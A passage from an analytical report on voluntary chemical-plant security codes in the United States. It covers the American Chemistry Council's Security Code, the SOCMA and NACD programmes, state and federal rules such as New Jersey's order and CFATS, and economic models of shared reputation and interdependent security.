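| June 2005 | 150 | A Department of Homeland Security (DHS) official |
| July 2005 | 128 | Durbin, for the ACC |
| January 2006 | 135 | GAO |
| May 2006 | more than 120 | Phillips, for the ACC |

The higher counts from mid-2005 were probably out of date. By Durbin's figure, the ACC had lost a third of its members in five years. In the 1990s, when companies mostly assessed themselves, membership had been growing among the firms King and Lenox studied.

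The timing fits the officials' explanation, but it does not show that the Security Code drove companies away. In June 2002 the board adopted compulsory certification along with the code, over some members' objections to the cost. A company that resigned in 2003 might have wanted to avoid the security requirements, the certification audits or the membership dues.

The departures may have removed few dangerous plants from the code. ACC members had about 1,000 RMP facilities (sites that had to file accident plans with EPA) in both GAO's 2003 and 2006 reports. Either the companies that left had few such plants, or other members had bought them, or the ACC was repeating an old estimate.

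Most chemical manufacturers had never belonged to the council. In 1996 about nine in ten firms in King and Lenox's sample were not members. Nash argues that the industry's reputation depends mostly on a few large companies, which the public recognises and blames, and which can afford the fixed costs of a code. A small firm gains little from a better image for the whole industry, and it can enjoy many of the benefits of an association's lobbying without paying to belong.

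Nash's argument fits King and Lenox's finding that large and well-known firms were more likely to join. There is little direct testimony about why firms stayed outside. For its 2006 report, GAO interviewed 16 trade associations and 20 of their member companies, so it did not hear from companies that belonged to no association.

### SOCMA: three years under the code

The Synthetic Organic Chemical Manufacturers Association (SOCMA) licensed Responsible Care from the ACC for about 15 years before leaving the program, and it made the Security Code compulsory for its own members in December 2002. Matthew Barmasse told the Senate on SOCMA's behalf that about 90 percent of its members were small businesses by the government's definition (*Testimony of Matthew Barmasse*, 2005). About half had sales below $25 million and fewer than 100 employees, according to Chemical Processing's *SOCMA makes a momentous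 move* (2005).

SOCMA surveyed these smaller companies and found that 40 percent had no manager dedicated to environment, health and safety, which Responsible Care covers. Among companies that did have one, turnover in the post was roughly 25 percent, as Pharmaceutical Technology's *SOCMA Launches ChemStewards Program* (2006) reported.

A bulk chemical plant makes the same product around the clock, while a specialty plant typically works in batches and may use the same vessel for different products. Barmasse explained that the chemicals on a specialty site could change weekly or even daily, and the danger changed with them. The ACC's scoring method did not suit such plants well, because a company scored each process by its worst possible release. A plant that held a very toxic ingredient for one month a year could score high in that month and low in the other eleven.

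SOCMA therefore wrote its own method for assessing vulnerability. By July 2005 more than a thousand organisations had downloaded it, several times the number of SOCMA members.

Barmasse argued that constant change also protected batch plants because it made an attack hard to plan. Many of these plants were in ordinary industrial parks and did not look like chemical works. This could protect them from a stranger choosing a target from the road, but it would not hinder an employee who knew the production schedule. Frequent change also makes an assessment go out of date sooner than at a bulk plant.

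Despite all this, nearly every SOCMA member met the code's requirements. The last deadline passed in June 2005, and in September SOCMA announced that it was dropping Responsible Care. Its president, Joseph Acker, told Pharmaceutical Technology that the programme had been designed for large manufacturers and was "really a one-size-fits-all approach". He told Chemical Processing that members wanted more flexibility and that money was not SOCMA's own reason, since it paid the ACC no fees.

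The security rules may not have been the main objection. Acker said the decision followed an 18-month review, which would have begun around March 2004. According to EPA, SOCMA's members were due to start adopting Responsible Care's new management system, with outside certification, in 2004. For a firm without a safety manager, a certified management system was probably a bigger burden than a fence, because someone has to run it every year.

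SOCMA's replacement program, ChemStewards, began in January 2006. It has three tiers: fundamentals, enhanced performance and excellence. Each company chose its own tier, whereas a plant's tier under the Security Code depended on the danger it posed. Acker expected 40 to 50 companies to start in the lowest tier and most of the others in the middle one.

Security was compulsory for companies in every tier. A new member had six months to assess an RMP facility and twelve to assess any other site. It had two years from joining to make improvements, and outsiders had to verify those at RMP facilities within 27 months.

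SOCMA's rules were weaker than the ACC's in two respects:

- They contained no specific requirements for the security of computers or the supply chain. SOCMA told GAO that most small companies did not use control systems that a cyber attack could disrupt.
- Only RMP facilities needed outsiders to verify their physical improvements. SOCMA members outside the ACC ran 273 plants, and 196 of these were not RMP facilities. Some of the 196 would have been exempt under the Security Code anyway, as Tier 4 plants.

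SOCMA and the ACC were both moving to repeated checks of management systems. SOCMA planned to designate a verifier to visit most of its members every three years, and the ACC's new certificates also had to be renewed every three years. Acker said SOCMA had modelled its checks on those of the chemical distributors.

The split was not simply a revolt of small firms against large ones. In early 2006 the chair of SOCMA's board was a vice-president of Dow Chemical, an ACC member, and companies in both associations could stay with Responsible Care. SOCMA's *ChemStewards 2.0* describes the new programme as having run for 20 years.

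### The distributors' own code

Chemical distributors buy from manufacturers, repackage or blend the goods in warehouses, and resell them. The National Association of Chemical Distributors (NACD) had 253 member companies in 2005. Since 1991 it had required all members to follow its Responsible Distribution Process, a health, safety and environmental code.

According to Nash, distributors wanted a code because of pressure from their suppliers. Responsible Care required ACC members to check how distributors handled their chemicals, and supply contracts let manufacturers audit distributors freely. A distributor with a dozen suppliers might face a dozen different audits, so one shared audit was easier. NACD wrote its own rules because many of its members also bought from manufacturers outside the ACC.

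NACD tightened its checks in stages:

- Companies first assessed themselves, with the first reports due on 1 July 1992. The board suspended several that missed the date, and all of them later complied and rejoined.
- From October 1994 companies had to post their written policies to Underwriters Laboratories, an outside testing firm. In 1995 NACD expelled three that refused.
- In May 1998 NACD voted for on-site audits by a single contractor, Science Applications International Corporation. It expelled nine companies that refused them.

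Sources give different dates for the start of NACD's on-site audits. GAO's 2006 report gives January 1998 in its main text and January 1999 in an appendix. NACD has also said that on-site verification had been a condition of membership since 1997, and Bulk Transporter's *NACD member companies achieve RDP verification* gives the same year. January 1999 is almost certainly right, because NACD did not vote for the audits until May 1998 and both passages in GAO's report put the end of the first three-year cycle in December 2001. Byer's *NACD hits 50 next year*, written when he was the association's president, also dates the decision to 1998.

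The audits were less frequent than one would expect from the three-year rule. The second cycle ran from January 2003 to December 2005, and Bulk Transporter counts third-cycle results from January 2007, so the cycles began four years apart, with a year between them. NACD added security rules to its code in April 2002 and vulnerability assessments in January 2006. Both changes fell in years between cycles, so NACD may have used the gaps to let members catch up.

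According to ACD (formerly NACD), one of its officials told the Senate that distributors were the first part of the chemical industry to require security measures after September 2001. This is correct by date of adoption, since NACD adopted its rules about two months before the ACC did. But the ACC had announced in February 2002 that its rules were coming, and they required more than NACD's.

| | ACC's Security Code | NACD's Responsible Distribution Process |
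|---|---|---|
| Security rules adopted | June 2002 | April 2002 |
| Vulnerability assessments | Due by the end of 2003 at the latest | Required from January 2006, due by June 2006 |
| Customers and carriers | Covered by general practices for the supply chain | Members must check that customers buy chemicals for a proper use, and scrutinise hired truckers |
| Who does the outside check | Anyone credible whom the company picks | One firm that NACD designates |
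| What the check covers | Physical security measures that the company chose | Whether all the practices that NACD requires are in place |
| How often | Once | Every three years |
| Which sites | Every plant in Tiers 1 to 3 | At first, one site per company |
| Expulsions | None by April 2002 | 20 by January 2006 |

NACD's system was stronger on enforcement. Its 20 expulsions equalled about 8 percent of its 2005 membership, and a company could not choose a friendly auditor. If an audit found problems, the company had a year to correct them and paid for the second visit. But NACD kept the names of expelled companies secret, so people living near a warehouse could not find out that it had failed.

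The ACC's code required companies to do more about security. Until 2006 a distributor could pass its audit without studying how someone might attack its warehouse. The ACC's checks also covered more sites. Byer says that NACD later required companies to have a fifth of their sites audited every three years "instead of just one facility". At one site per company, a full cycle would have covered 253 of the members' 1,380 or so sites, or 18 percent. Neither association had outsiders judge whether a site's protection was good enough to stop an attack.

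NACD's delay over vulnerability assessments was partly due to the lack of a suitable method. An association that GAO did not name, whose members "package and distribute chemicals", complained that no existing tool suited their kind of site. NACD eventually wrote its own method. Distributors' small size must have mattered as well. Gibson (2018) describes the typical NACD distributor as having 26 employees at three sites, or about nine per site. One company method that the ACC reprinted for its members called for an assessment team of five to eight.

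The older parts of NACD's code probably added little work for sites already covered by EPA's accident rules. EPA told distributors that many of the code's elements resembled the agency's Program 2 requirements, the middle of its three levels of accident prevention. Fridley (2019) reports that NACD has since added a separate security code that includes many of the federal rules for high-risk chemical sites.

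### Carriers and the partner programme

The ACC tried to bring in non-manufacturers through a partner programme open to carriers, warehouses and logistics companies, which then had to follow Responsible Care. According to Inbound Logistics' *Taking Responsibility For Responsible Care*, the ACC and its Canadian counterpart at first urged carriers to adopt all of Responsible Care, though many of its practices made no sense outside a factory. Harmac, an Ontario trucking company, went through its first check in Canada as if it made chemicals, and its head of security wondered how it could show that its research and development complied. The Canadian association later condensed the 151 verification points into 37 for carriers.

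Both associations wrote versions of their codes for service companies, but the US programme stayed small. GAO counted almost 90 partners in 2003, and Inbound Logistics later reported 70, with close to 20 recent applications. Most partners were railways and bulk truck lines, including all the largest US railways. Most truckers that carry small mixed loads did not join.

The main problem was that partners got less business than they had hoped for. Phillips, who ran Responsible Care for the ACC, told the magazine that the programme had begun as a marketing tool for carriers and had worked only "to a certain degree". Dues could reach tens of thousands of dollars. The ACC believed that ordering its members to hire only partners would break antitrust law. It planned to ask members how much of their freight went to partners and publish the answers, hoping that peer pressure would increase the share.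 Some members went further on their own. One offered to pay its best carriers' dues, and others planned to phase out carriers that had not joined.

### Firms that used chemicals

GAO found that three of the 16 chemical trade associations it studied, the ACC, SOCMA and NACD, required members to assess their vulnerabilities, act on the results and have an outsider check the work. Most of the rest offered guidelines, meetings or software, and several had members that used or sold chemicals but made few of them.

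| Association | Members | What it did about security | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Fertilizer Institute | about 190 | Recommended a code that it had modelled on the ACC's, with tiers and deadlines | Members ranged from manufacturers to farm shops |
| National Petrochemical and Refiners Association | about 450 | Wrote an assessment method with the American Petroleum Institute and held workshops | Port security law already covered most refineries and petrochemical plants |
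| Compressed Gas Association | 138 | Issued guidance on sites, transport and customers, drawing on the 2001 guidelines of the ACC, SOCMA and the Chlorine Institute | Federal food security law covered some members |
| Society of the Plastics Industry | about 1,100 | Set no requirements | Most members did not hold large amounts of hazardous chemicals |
| Chemical Producers and Distributors Association | 86 | Shared information at meetings | Members made and sold farm and garden chemicals |

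Refiners and plastics processors had understandable reasons for not writing a binding code. The Fertilizer Institute's decision is harder to explain. The institute evidently thought the ACC's approach suited its industry, since it copied the main features, but it made them voluntary, and GAO does not say why. Its members included small retailers, and an association that requires such firms to spend money as a condition of membership may lose many of them.

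Nash's work suggests another reason why associations of chemical users did so little. Of the thousands of national trade associations in the United States, she found only about seven with environmental codes, mostly in industries that the public distrusted. Those associations regulated what the public complained about. Forest and paper companies, for instance, commissioned polls showing that about 55 percent of people doubted the industry managed forests sustainably, and their association responded with a forestry code. The association had no binding rule on security, and few people thought of paper mills as storing dangerous gas.

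An official at a farm chemical company told GAO that many firms lacked information about threats in rural areas. The adhesives, paint and ammonia refrigeration associations could not find any members willing to talk to GAO about security, which may reflect caution as much as indifference.

Suppliers could have put pressure on users, because a waterworks or cold store has to buy its chemicals from someone. NACD's code required distributors to stop selling to customers whose practices conflicted with it. But the security rule NACD added in 2002 concerned the purpose of a purchase. It might catch a terrorist posing as a buyer, but a city waterworks with an unlocked gate would pass because it had a legitimate reason to buy chlorine.

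Barmasse told the Senate that the firms that stayed outside the code were mainly small users and unlikely to attract terrorists. That may be true of a rural fertiliser dealer, but it poorly describes large waterworks near cities.

### Cost, fit, customers and free riding

Companies and their associations most often gave cost as the reason for staying outside. Most of the associations GAO contacted called cost a challenge for some of their members, and two asked for federal money to help companies comply with voluntary programmes such as Responsible Care. A bill in Congress would have given farm suppliers a tax credit for half of what they spent on protecting hazardous chemicals. Some of the figures support the firms' complaints about cost, although firms that want a subsidy have a motive to stress the expense.

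Isochem, Barmasse's employer, had 93 employees and about $25 million in sales at its plant near Buffalo, New York. It spent more than $750,000, or about 3 percent of one year's sales, on security in the four years after the attacks, including fences, guards, background checks and a siren to alert the community. That is not far below the average of $1 million a site that the ACC's estimate implies for its members, many of which were far larger. Isochem made phosgene, a highly toxic gas, so most small firms would have needed to spend less. But the comparison shows that the cost of protecting a site does not fall in proportion to the size of the company that owns it.

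The complaint that the code did not fit has good support, because SOCMA, NACD and the carriers each found independently that rules for large factories needed rewriting for their own work. But a poor fit explains only why a group would want a different code, not why the fertiliser makers adopted a similar one and left it optional.

Whether a code was enforced seems to have depended most on customers and suppliers. Distributors relied on manufacturers that had the right to audit them and could take their business elsewhere. A group of 18 manufacturers paid for a further check on distributors that handled especially hazardous chemicals, which covered how they unloaded a truck as well as whether they had a written procedure. NACD could expel companies and survive because membership helped its remaining members sell. Carriers that joined the ACC's programme received no comparable reward, and their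 numbers stayed low.

Manufacturers responded to their own customers in the same way. In 1999 Ford and General Motors told their direct suppliers to get certified under ISO 14001, the international environmental management standard. The ACC later built one of its two certification schemes on that standard, partly so that members could satisfy customers and the association with a single audit. No buyer put similar pressure on suppliers over security. A car maker has a reason to care whether its paint supplier pollutes, since the public may blame both, but it has less reason to ask about the supplier's guards.

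Free riding, in which a firm benefits from others' efforts without sharing the cost, is harder to prove. Outsiders had the opportunity, because the ACC put its security guidance on public websites and ran a threat information centre that was free to any chemical business. In July 2005 the centre had almost 600 participants, while the ACC had 128 members. Industry officials told GAO in 2003 that firms outside the ACC might not be addressing security, and that their failure to act could damage public confidence in the voluntary effort.

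Outsiders did not necessarily neglect their plants. A company that downloaded free guidance may have been avoiding the cost of membership, but it may also have been using the guidance to build a fence. The records list both free riders and firms that could not afford the dues simply as non-members, and telling them apart would have required site inspections. In July 2005 Durbin told the Senate that "no doubt" many non-members had taken steps comparable to those of ACC members, but he did not say how many.

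## How governments used the code in their own rules

The American Chemistry Council (ACC) had no power over firms outside its membership. Several governments, which did have that power, drew on the Security Code when they wrote rules for chemical sites. The Coast Guard accepted the code as one way for a port site to comply with federal law. New Jersey turned most of it into state practices and made them compulsory for chemical sites, whoever owned them. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) later ran a national programme with similar steps, but federal officials made the decisions that the code had left to companies.

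A regulator may borrow from a private code because the industry has already drafted it and many companies already follow it. But the regulator also risks taking on the code's weaknesses. Above all, the Security Code set no minimum level of protection, so much depended on what each government added.

### The Coast Guard: a substitute for a plan

Under the Maritime Transportation Security Act of 2002, sites in ports had to assess their vulnerabilities and write a security plan for the Coast Guard to approve. The plan had to explain how the site would control access, mark off restricted areas, handle cargo, monitor the grounds and respond to incidents. Owners could also use an "alternative security program", which the Code of Federal Regulations (2003) defines as a standard from an industry organisation or other third party that the head of the Coast Guard has found to give an equivalent level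 of security.

The first list of approved programs, published in October 2003 in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Approved Alternative Security Programs* (2003), had three entries, one each from the associations of casinos, of tugboat and barge operators, and of passenger vessel owners. The ACC received approval later, but before July 2005, when Rear Admiral Craig Bone, the Coast Guard's director of port security, described the approval to the Senate (Marine Link, *Coast Guard Admiral Testifies on Chemical Facility Security*, 2005).

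A member that used the code for a port site still had several things to do:

- It had to follow the approved programme in full, and the programme had to suit the site. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Alternative Security Program* (2003) sets out both conditions.
- It had to assess that particular site and verify that the measures were in place.
- It had to send the local Coast Guard commander, known as the Captain of the Port, a summary of the site's vulnerabilities and security measures on a standard form.

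Approved programmes reduced paperwork. According to Defense Media Network, a company in an approved programme does not have to write its own plan, and the Captain of the Port does not have to review a plan line by line.

Bone said that the Coast Guard still inspected sites that used an alternative programme. In the year after enforcement began in July 2004, the Coast Guard restricted or suspended operations at 45 port facilities, two of them in the chemical industry. Bulk Transporter's *US Coast Guard, Department of Homeland Security officials provide updates* reports that a 2018 amendment called for at least one unannounced inspection of each site a year.

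The code alone seems unlikely to have been equivalent to the federal rules, which required a drill every three months and an exercise every year, because it asked for training and drills but set no schedule. The equivalence presumably depended on the details that members filled in for each site and on the inspections that followed.

Few companies seem to have taken the option. Bone counted about 50 chemical operators that used an alternative programme of any kind, while about 270 ACC member sites came under the port law. Even if all 50 had used the ACC's programme, at one site each, they would have covered less than a fifth of those sites. Timing may be part of the reason. The ACC's programme was not on the first list, and some members had probably written their own plans by the time it was available.

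### New Jersey: the code without the membership

In September 2003, New Jersey's governor approved best practices for the chemical sector that the state's Department of Environmental Protection had drawn up with the industry. In *Testimony of Assistant Director Paul Baldauf, P.E*, Baldauf (2009) told Congress on the department's behalf that the practices were "predominantly derived" from the ACC's Security Code.

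New Jersey's chemical security best practices were mostly voluntary at first. According to Corporate Counsel Business Journal's *New Jersey's Chemical Security Best Practices and Open Questions*, state officials used them in inspections from 2003, and in June 2004 a state task force on domestic security adopted a "zero tolerance" policy towards certain important sites that had not implemented them.

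On 21 November 2005 New Jersey's attorney general and environment commissioner signed an order that made the practices compulsory. The order, reprinted in *Chemical Appendices* (2013), covered chemical, rubber and plastics, and chemical wholesaling sites that came under either of two state laws on dangerous chemicals and spills. It applied regardless of association membership, so it reached distributors and manufacturers that the ACC could not. PCI Magazine's *New Jersey Legislates to Protect Plants Against Terrorist Attacks* put the number of sites at 140 when the state announced the order, and Baldauf put it at 157 in 2009.

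The Kuehne Chemical Company plant in South Kearny shows why New Jersey focused on chemicals rather than council membership. The company estimated that a worst-case release of 180,000 pounds of chlorine could travel 14 miles, and 12 million people lived within that distance. The state's accident law applied to any site with at least 1,000 pounds of chlorine, while the federal threshold was 2,500 pounds.

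The order kept the code's basic sequence of assessment and improvement, and even relied on the same professional body, the Center for Chemical Process Safety, to approve assessment methods. But it changed who did the work and who could see it:

- A qualified security expert had to conduct the assessment, and the company had 120 days to finish it. The Security Code had let a company's own staff do the job.
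- The company had to keep its documents on site, where state inspectors could read them. The state promised to keep the contents confidential.
- If the plan identified a measure that was not yet in place, the company had to give a schedule for it or document that the cost outweighed the benefit.
- Employees and their unions had to have a chance to raise problems.
- The company had to report any breach of security to the state and the local police within 15 minutes of discovering it.

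Sites under New Jersey's toxic accident law also had to study whether they could use smaller stocks, safer chemicals or safer processes. They did not have to make these changes, but they had to explain any finding that one was impractical. If the invented plant had been in New Jersey, its managers would have had to write down why they rejected a smaller chlorine stock, and an inspector could have asked to see the reasons.

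The Chemistry Council of New Jersey, which represented about 100 manufacturers, objected that its members had already spent more than $100 million on security. Its spokesman complained in *New Security Mandated for Chemical Plants* that the state was "ending a spirit of cooperation by mandating things". The legal article in Corporate Counsel Business Journal warned that the order might take decisions about risk away from process engineers. The order required plants to study safer methods but not to adopt them, which answers much of that objection.

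Baldauf reported that compliance exceeded 98 percent. If he was counting sites, at most three of the 157 fell short. The figure deserves more weight than the ACC's completion rates because state officials had inspected each site several times. However, Baldauf was also asking Congress to give states like his a larger role and federal money. The figure measures whether companies did what the order required. Like the code, the order adjusted its demands to each site's risk and did not specify what kind of attacker a plant had to stop.

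All 45 chemical sites that had to study safer methods said they had already reduced their risks. About a third scheduled further changes, another 19 percent identified changes without scheduling them, and the rest found nothing more to do. In 2008 the state extended the requirement to 42 waterworks, food plants, refineries and power stations. By June 2009 its staff had reviewed 19 of the new studies and found all of them deficient, most often because the owner had missed possible alternatives or had not justified rejecting them. Baldauf attributed this to inexperience, since chemical companies had worked with such ideas for years. The chemical sites had also done the exercise once before.

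The state's older accident law applied to more than 300 water and wastewater plants in 1987 and to 13 by 2009. Baldauf credited most of the drop to safer methods and plant mergers. Owners who gave up chlorine gas no longer had to do the law's paperwork, an incentive that no code for chemical makers could offer the makers' customers.

Other states besides New Jersey also acted. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Legislative Approaches to Chemical Facility Security* (2006), Maryland required sites that filed federal accident plans, except fertiliser retailers, to assess and address their vulnerabilities, and New York had its officials review chemical plants and recommend improvements.

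### The federal standards

Members of Congress had proposed chemical security laws since 2001. By 2005 DHS, GAO and much of the industry agreed that a law was necessary, but they disagreed on whether it should make plants consider safer chemicals. In October 2006 Congress passed a spending law that gave DHS authority over high-risk sites for three years but did not settle that question.

DHS issued the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS) in April 2007, with a process that resembled the Security Code's. A site was screened and placed in one of four tiers, then assessed its vulnerabilities and wrote a plan to address them. Under CFATS, however, DHS made the final decisions instead of the company.

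| Step | Security Code of 2002 | CFATS |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Companies in the ACC, and for a time SOCMA | Any site with more than a set amount of one of 322 chemicals, unless exempt |
| Ranking | The company scores its own plants | The site sends in data; DHS decides whether it is high-risk and assigns a tier |
| Effect of the tier | Mainly sets deadlines, with lighter duties in Tier 4 | Sets how strict the security requirements are |
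| Assessment | The company uses an approved method and keeps the result | The site submits the result, and DHS can reject it |
| Security measures | The company decides what is enough | The site chooses its measures, but they must meet DHS's standards for its tier |
| Outside check | One visit by a verifier whom the company picks | DHS reviews the plan and inspects the site |
| Persistent failure | Pressure from the ACC, and possibly expulsion | An order to comply, then fines, then closure |

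The fifth and sixth rows contain what GAO had found missing from the code. DHS used performance standards, the kind of rule Webber had asked for in 2001. It could reject a plan for falling short of them, but not for lacking a particular measure. If DHS found that a site had not secured its perimeter, for instance, it could send the plan back without telling the owner to build an eight-foot fence.

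The resemblance does not prove that DHS copied the code, because tiers and vulnerability assessments were common in security work and federal scientists had helped develop the methods that ACC members used. The ACC told the Senate in 2018 that the code served as "a model for regulatory programs" and was a "terrific complement" to CFATS. The second description is easier to support, because a member that had already assessed its plants would have had much of the material DHS wanted.

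CFATS also allowed private programmes. According to the Congressional Research Service, a high-risk site could use an alternative security program to prepare its assessment and plan, provided that the result met DHS's requirements for its tier. DHS still had to approve the plan. *Mapping Alternative Routes to CFATS Compliance* (Barbosa, 2012) reports that companies relied almost entirely on DHS's own online tool until the ACC began working with the department to revise the alternative program.

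According to DHS, more than 40,000 sites had sent in data by the time the federal programme ended, and it was regulating roughly 3,200 of them as high-risk. DHS considered theft and sabotage as well as toxic releases, so the rules could cover a site whose chemicals posed no danger to neighbours but could be used to make a bomb. The law exempted port sites, waterworks, sewage plants, nuclear sites, and certain military and energy facilities.

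DHS had to decide on every plan, which took time. By December 2014, more than seven years after the rule took effect, it had approved the plans of 900 sites, a minority of those it regulated. The Congressional Research Service cited the amount of detail in the plans, the management of the programme and a shortage of inspectors as reasons for the delay. By the ACC's count, its Tier 1 plants had finished their improvements and outside checks within three years of the code's adoption, but their verifiers did not have to judge whether a plan was good enough.

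Even when a law applied to everyone, regulators could miss companies that failed to report. In April 2013 a fertiliser distributor's site exploded in West, Texas. The company appeared to have held enough of the listed chemicals to have to report to DHS, but it had never done so. DHS had been looking for sites that failed to report but had not identified this one.

### Protection from lawsuits

DHS has also approved the Security Code under the SAFETY Act, according to the American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Security Code*. Congress passed the Act in 2002, as part of the law that created the department, to encourage companies to develop and use anti-terrorism technologies, which can include services and management programmes. *50.203 General*, a section of the federal procurement rules, explains that the Act protects sellers of approved technologies, and others in the supply and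 distribution chain, from some legal risk.

According to Chemical Processing's *CFATS E-News*, designation limits a company's liability if terrorists attack and the approved technology is involved. Certification gives stronger protection because it creates a presumption that a court should immediately dismiss a lawsuit over such an attack. The code's approval brings at least some limit on liability.

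The limit on liability could be valuable to a chemical company, because lawsuits after an attack had been one of the industry's worries since 2001. It also gives companies a reason to join the ACC, since a nonmember that downloads and follows the code probably cannot claim the same protection. But it weakens the threat of lawsuits, one of the few outside pressures on companies to spend more on security.

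The arrangement gave DHS some influence over the code's text. After the 2021 revision, the American Chemistry Council told members that the deadline for adopting the new version might move while it waited for SAFETY Act approval. The SAFETY Act review covers the programme as a whole and does not establish whether a particular plant is secure.

### After the federal rules lapsed

Congress never made CFATS permanent. It repeatedly extended the authority, often in spending laws, but let it lapse in July 2023, after which DHS discontinued the programme. Since then, according to GAO's *Chemical Security*, published in September 2026, high-risk sites have been responsible for finding and reducing their own security risks. GAO estimated that 89 million people lived or worked near a site with high-risk chemicals in 2025.

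The government also has less capacity to help. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the part of DHS that ran CFATS, had 214 staff working on the chemical sector in fiscal year 2024 and 52 in 2025. It has offered a voluntary programme called ChemLock, but it can no longer order a site to improve its security.

The rules that apply to a chemical site in late 2026 therefore depend on where it is and which associations its owner has joined.

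| Site | Main security rules |
|---|---|
| In a port, under the maritime law | Coast Guard rules, with inspections |
| Chemical plant covered by New Jersey's order | State practices, with inspections |
| ACC member's plant elsewhere | The Security Code |
| Chemical distributor's warehouse elsewhere | Its association's code, if it belongs |
| Other manufacturer's plant elsewhere | Often none, unless the state or another association has its own |

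New Jersey's order shows how long a private code can remain part of a public rule. The New Jersey Department of Environmental Protection's *Security at Chemical and Petroleum Facilities* describes the practices as mandatory and offers the ACC's July 2002 guide for download.

When the ACC made outside review optional in 2021, federal inspectors were still visiting its members' high-risk plants. Those visits stopped in 2023, and the code again became the main set of security rules at most of its members' inland plants, as it had been before 2007. A member can now meet the code's checking requirement without any outsider examining the plant's security. Members also again bear compliance costs that competitors outside the ACC can avoid entirely. In September 2024 the American Chemistry Council (2024) urged Congress to reinstate the federal programme.

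When CFATS ended, members and non-members alike lost the ability to check people against the government's terrorist watchlist. CFATS had required sites to check employees and some visitors. Private companies cannot search the list themselves, so no association can replace these checks. Agency officials and the industry representatives GAO interviewed called this the most serious problem since the programme ended, because a site may now unknowingly hire someone with terrorist ties. In May 2026 the agency was still exploring whether its remaining powers would let it offer the checks again, and GAO recommended that DHS set up a voluntary way for companies to use them.

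## Whether a member-only code can secure a whole sector

Governments eventually wrote rules of their own for plants outside the Security Code, but that does not settle whether a member-only code could ever have been enough. The argument that it could has four premises:

1. The firms whose plants pose the greatest danger join the association.
2. Members do what the code requires.
3. The code is strict enough to prevent most attacks or limit the harm they do.
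4. Firms outside the association follow its members' example, or matter little.

If the premises are only partly true, the shortfalls compound. In a hypothetical case where members' plants account for half of the sector's danger, nine in ten members comply, and compliance removes 60 percent of the danger at a plant, the code removes 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.6, or 27 percent, of the sector's danger. The reduction would be smaller if attackers responded by moving to plants outside the code.

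### A shared reputation

A firm might accept a costly code because the public judges its industry as a whole. King and Lenox, with their colleague Michael Barnett, call this shared standing a reputation commons. Firms share their industry's good name as farmers share a pasture, and one careless firm can spoil it for everyone. *Banks' Reputation Commons* explains that when one organisation badly violates what people expect of it, all the others that depend on the industry's standing can face sanctions.

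According to Nash, the public's opinion of the entire oil industry fell after the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled oil in 1989. A trade journal urged companies to build trust as a group because acting responsibly alone was not enough, and the American Petroleum Institute introduced an environmental code the next year. Drug makers, by contrast, had no plans for a code, although a 1998 study attributed more than 100,000 US deaths a year to the side effects of medicines. Patients feel the benefits of medicines themselves, but bulk chemical makers sell mostly to other manufacturers, so the public hears about their accidents, sees little of the good they do and has trouble telling the companies apart.

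The wish to protect the chemical industry's reputation helps explain why large, well-known chemical companies joined the ACC. This motive is much weaker for the businesses that used chemicals, which held the largest stocks of the most dangerous ones. A city waterworks does not depend on the industry's reputation. If attackers ruptured its chlorine tank, the companies that make chlorine would probably share the blame, but the waterworks has no reason to consider that harm when deciding whether to hire a guard. The premise that the riskiest firms join is therefore plausible for makers of bulk chemicals but false for many of their customers.

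*Weak Links and the Management of Reputational Interdependencies*, a study of how European chlorine companies acted together, argues that an industry's reputation is increasingly a "weak link" good, meaning that the worst performer sets the level for everyone. If so, ACC members gained little by pulling far ahead of other firms and had good reason to help them catch up. This fits the free guidance they gave to non-members.

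Reputation depends on what people can see. Until someone attacks, a fence that only looks strong helps a company's reputation as much as a strong one. The reputation that chemical companies share therefore gives them more reason to join a code and comply with its visible parts than to make it strict.

### When one firm's protection depends on another's

One firm's weak security can also harm another firm directly. In December 1988 a bomb destroyed Pan Am flight 103 over Lockerbie, Scotland. Terrorists had checked in the bag containing it with another airline in Malta, and the bag changed planes at Frankfurt and London without inspection. It could have got through however carefully Pan Am had checked its own passengers' luggage.

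Two economists, Howard Kunreuther and Geoffrey Heal, built a model of this problem. Kunreuther and Heal (2002), in *Interdependent Security*, start with two identical firms, each of which must decide whether to pay for protection. The model has four quantities:

- p is the chance that an unprotected firm suffers a loss that begins on its own property.
- q is the chance that a loss spreads to a firm from the other one, if the other is unprotected.
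- L is the size of the loss.
- c is the cost of protection.

Protection removes the risk that starts at a firm's own facilities but not the risk that comes from another firm. A firm can suffer the loss only once, just as a plane can be blown up only once.

Suppose first that the other firm protects itself, so nothing can spread. Protection costs c, and going without it costs pL on average. A firm therefore protects itself if

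c < pL

Now suppose that the other firm does not protect itself. A firm that pays for protection still faces the risk of a loss from next door, so its expected cost is c + qL. A firm that does not pay faces pL + (1 − p)qL, where the (1 − p) is there because a loss from next door matters only if the firm has not already suffered one of its own. Protection is worthwhile if

c + qL < pL + (1 − p)qL

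which simplifies to

c < p(1 − q)L

This threshold is lower because protection now buys less. With probability q, the firm would have suffered the loss anyway.

Kunreuther and Heal use p = 0.1, q = 0.2, L = 1,000 and c = 95. With these values, a firm's cost threshold for protecting itself is 100 if the other firm protects itself and 80 if it does not. The cost of 95 lies between the two.

| Expected cost to a firm | The other firm protects itself | The other firm does not |
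|---|---|---|
| It protects itself | 95 | 295 |
| It does not | 100 | 280 |

A firm saves 5 by protecting itself if the other firm does the same, but loses 15 if the other does not. When both firms are protected, or neither is, neither gains by switching alone. Two sensible firms could therefore stay unprotected indefinitely, each waiting for the other, at a cost of 280 each instead of the 95 each would bear if both were protected.

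In this situation an association can do a lot with little power, because it only has to convince each firm that the others will act. Each firm then has its own reason to follow. The Security Code's deadlines and signed statements might be enough to convince them.

Promises would not be enough if protection cost more than 100. A firm would then save money by staying unprotected whatever the other firm did, even though both would be better off if both were protected, at any cost up to 280. Members would have a reason to make the promise and break it, so the association would need to detect and punish those who did. The ACC seldom punished anyone. Whether members could be trusted to comply depends partly on how the cost of protection compared with their own expected losses, which nobody measured.

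Some evidence suggests that members' commitment varied. Nash describes a 1995 study in which researchers sorted 16 mid-sized firms under the older Responsible Care codes into four groups. "Drifters" did little more than write down what they already did, "promoters" used the programme mainly for their image, "adopters" found it a valuable tool, and "leaders" put significant resources into it. The Security Code had firmer deadlines and an outside check, and members reported high completion rates, so compliance by members is the best supported of the four premises.

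### Tipping the rest

The model also gives the best theoretical reason to think a code for some firms could secure all of them. In a second paper with the same main title, *Interdependent Security*, Heal and Kunreuther (2004) allow firms to differ and ask whether a few can "tip" the others into protecting themselves.

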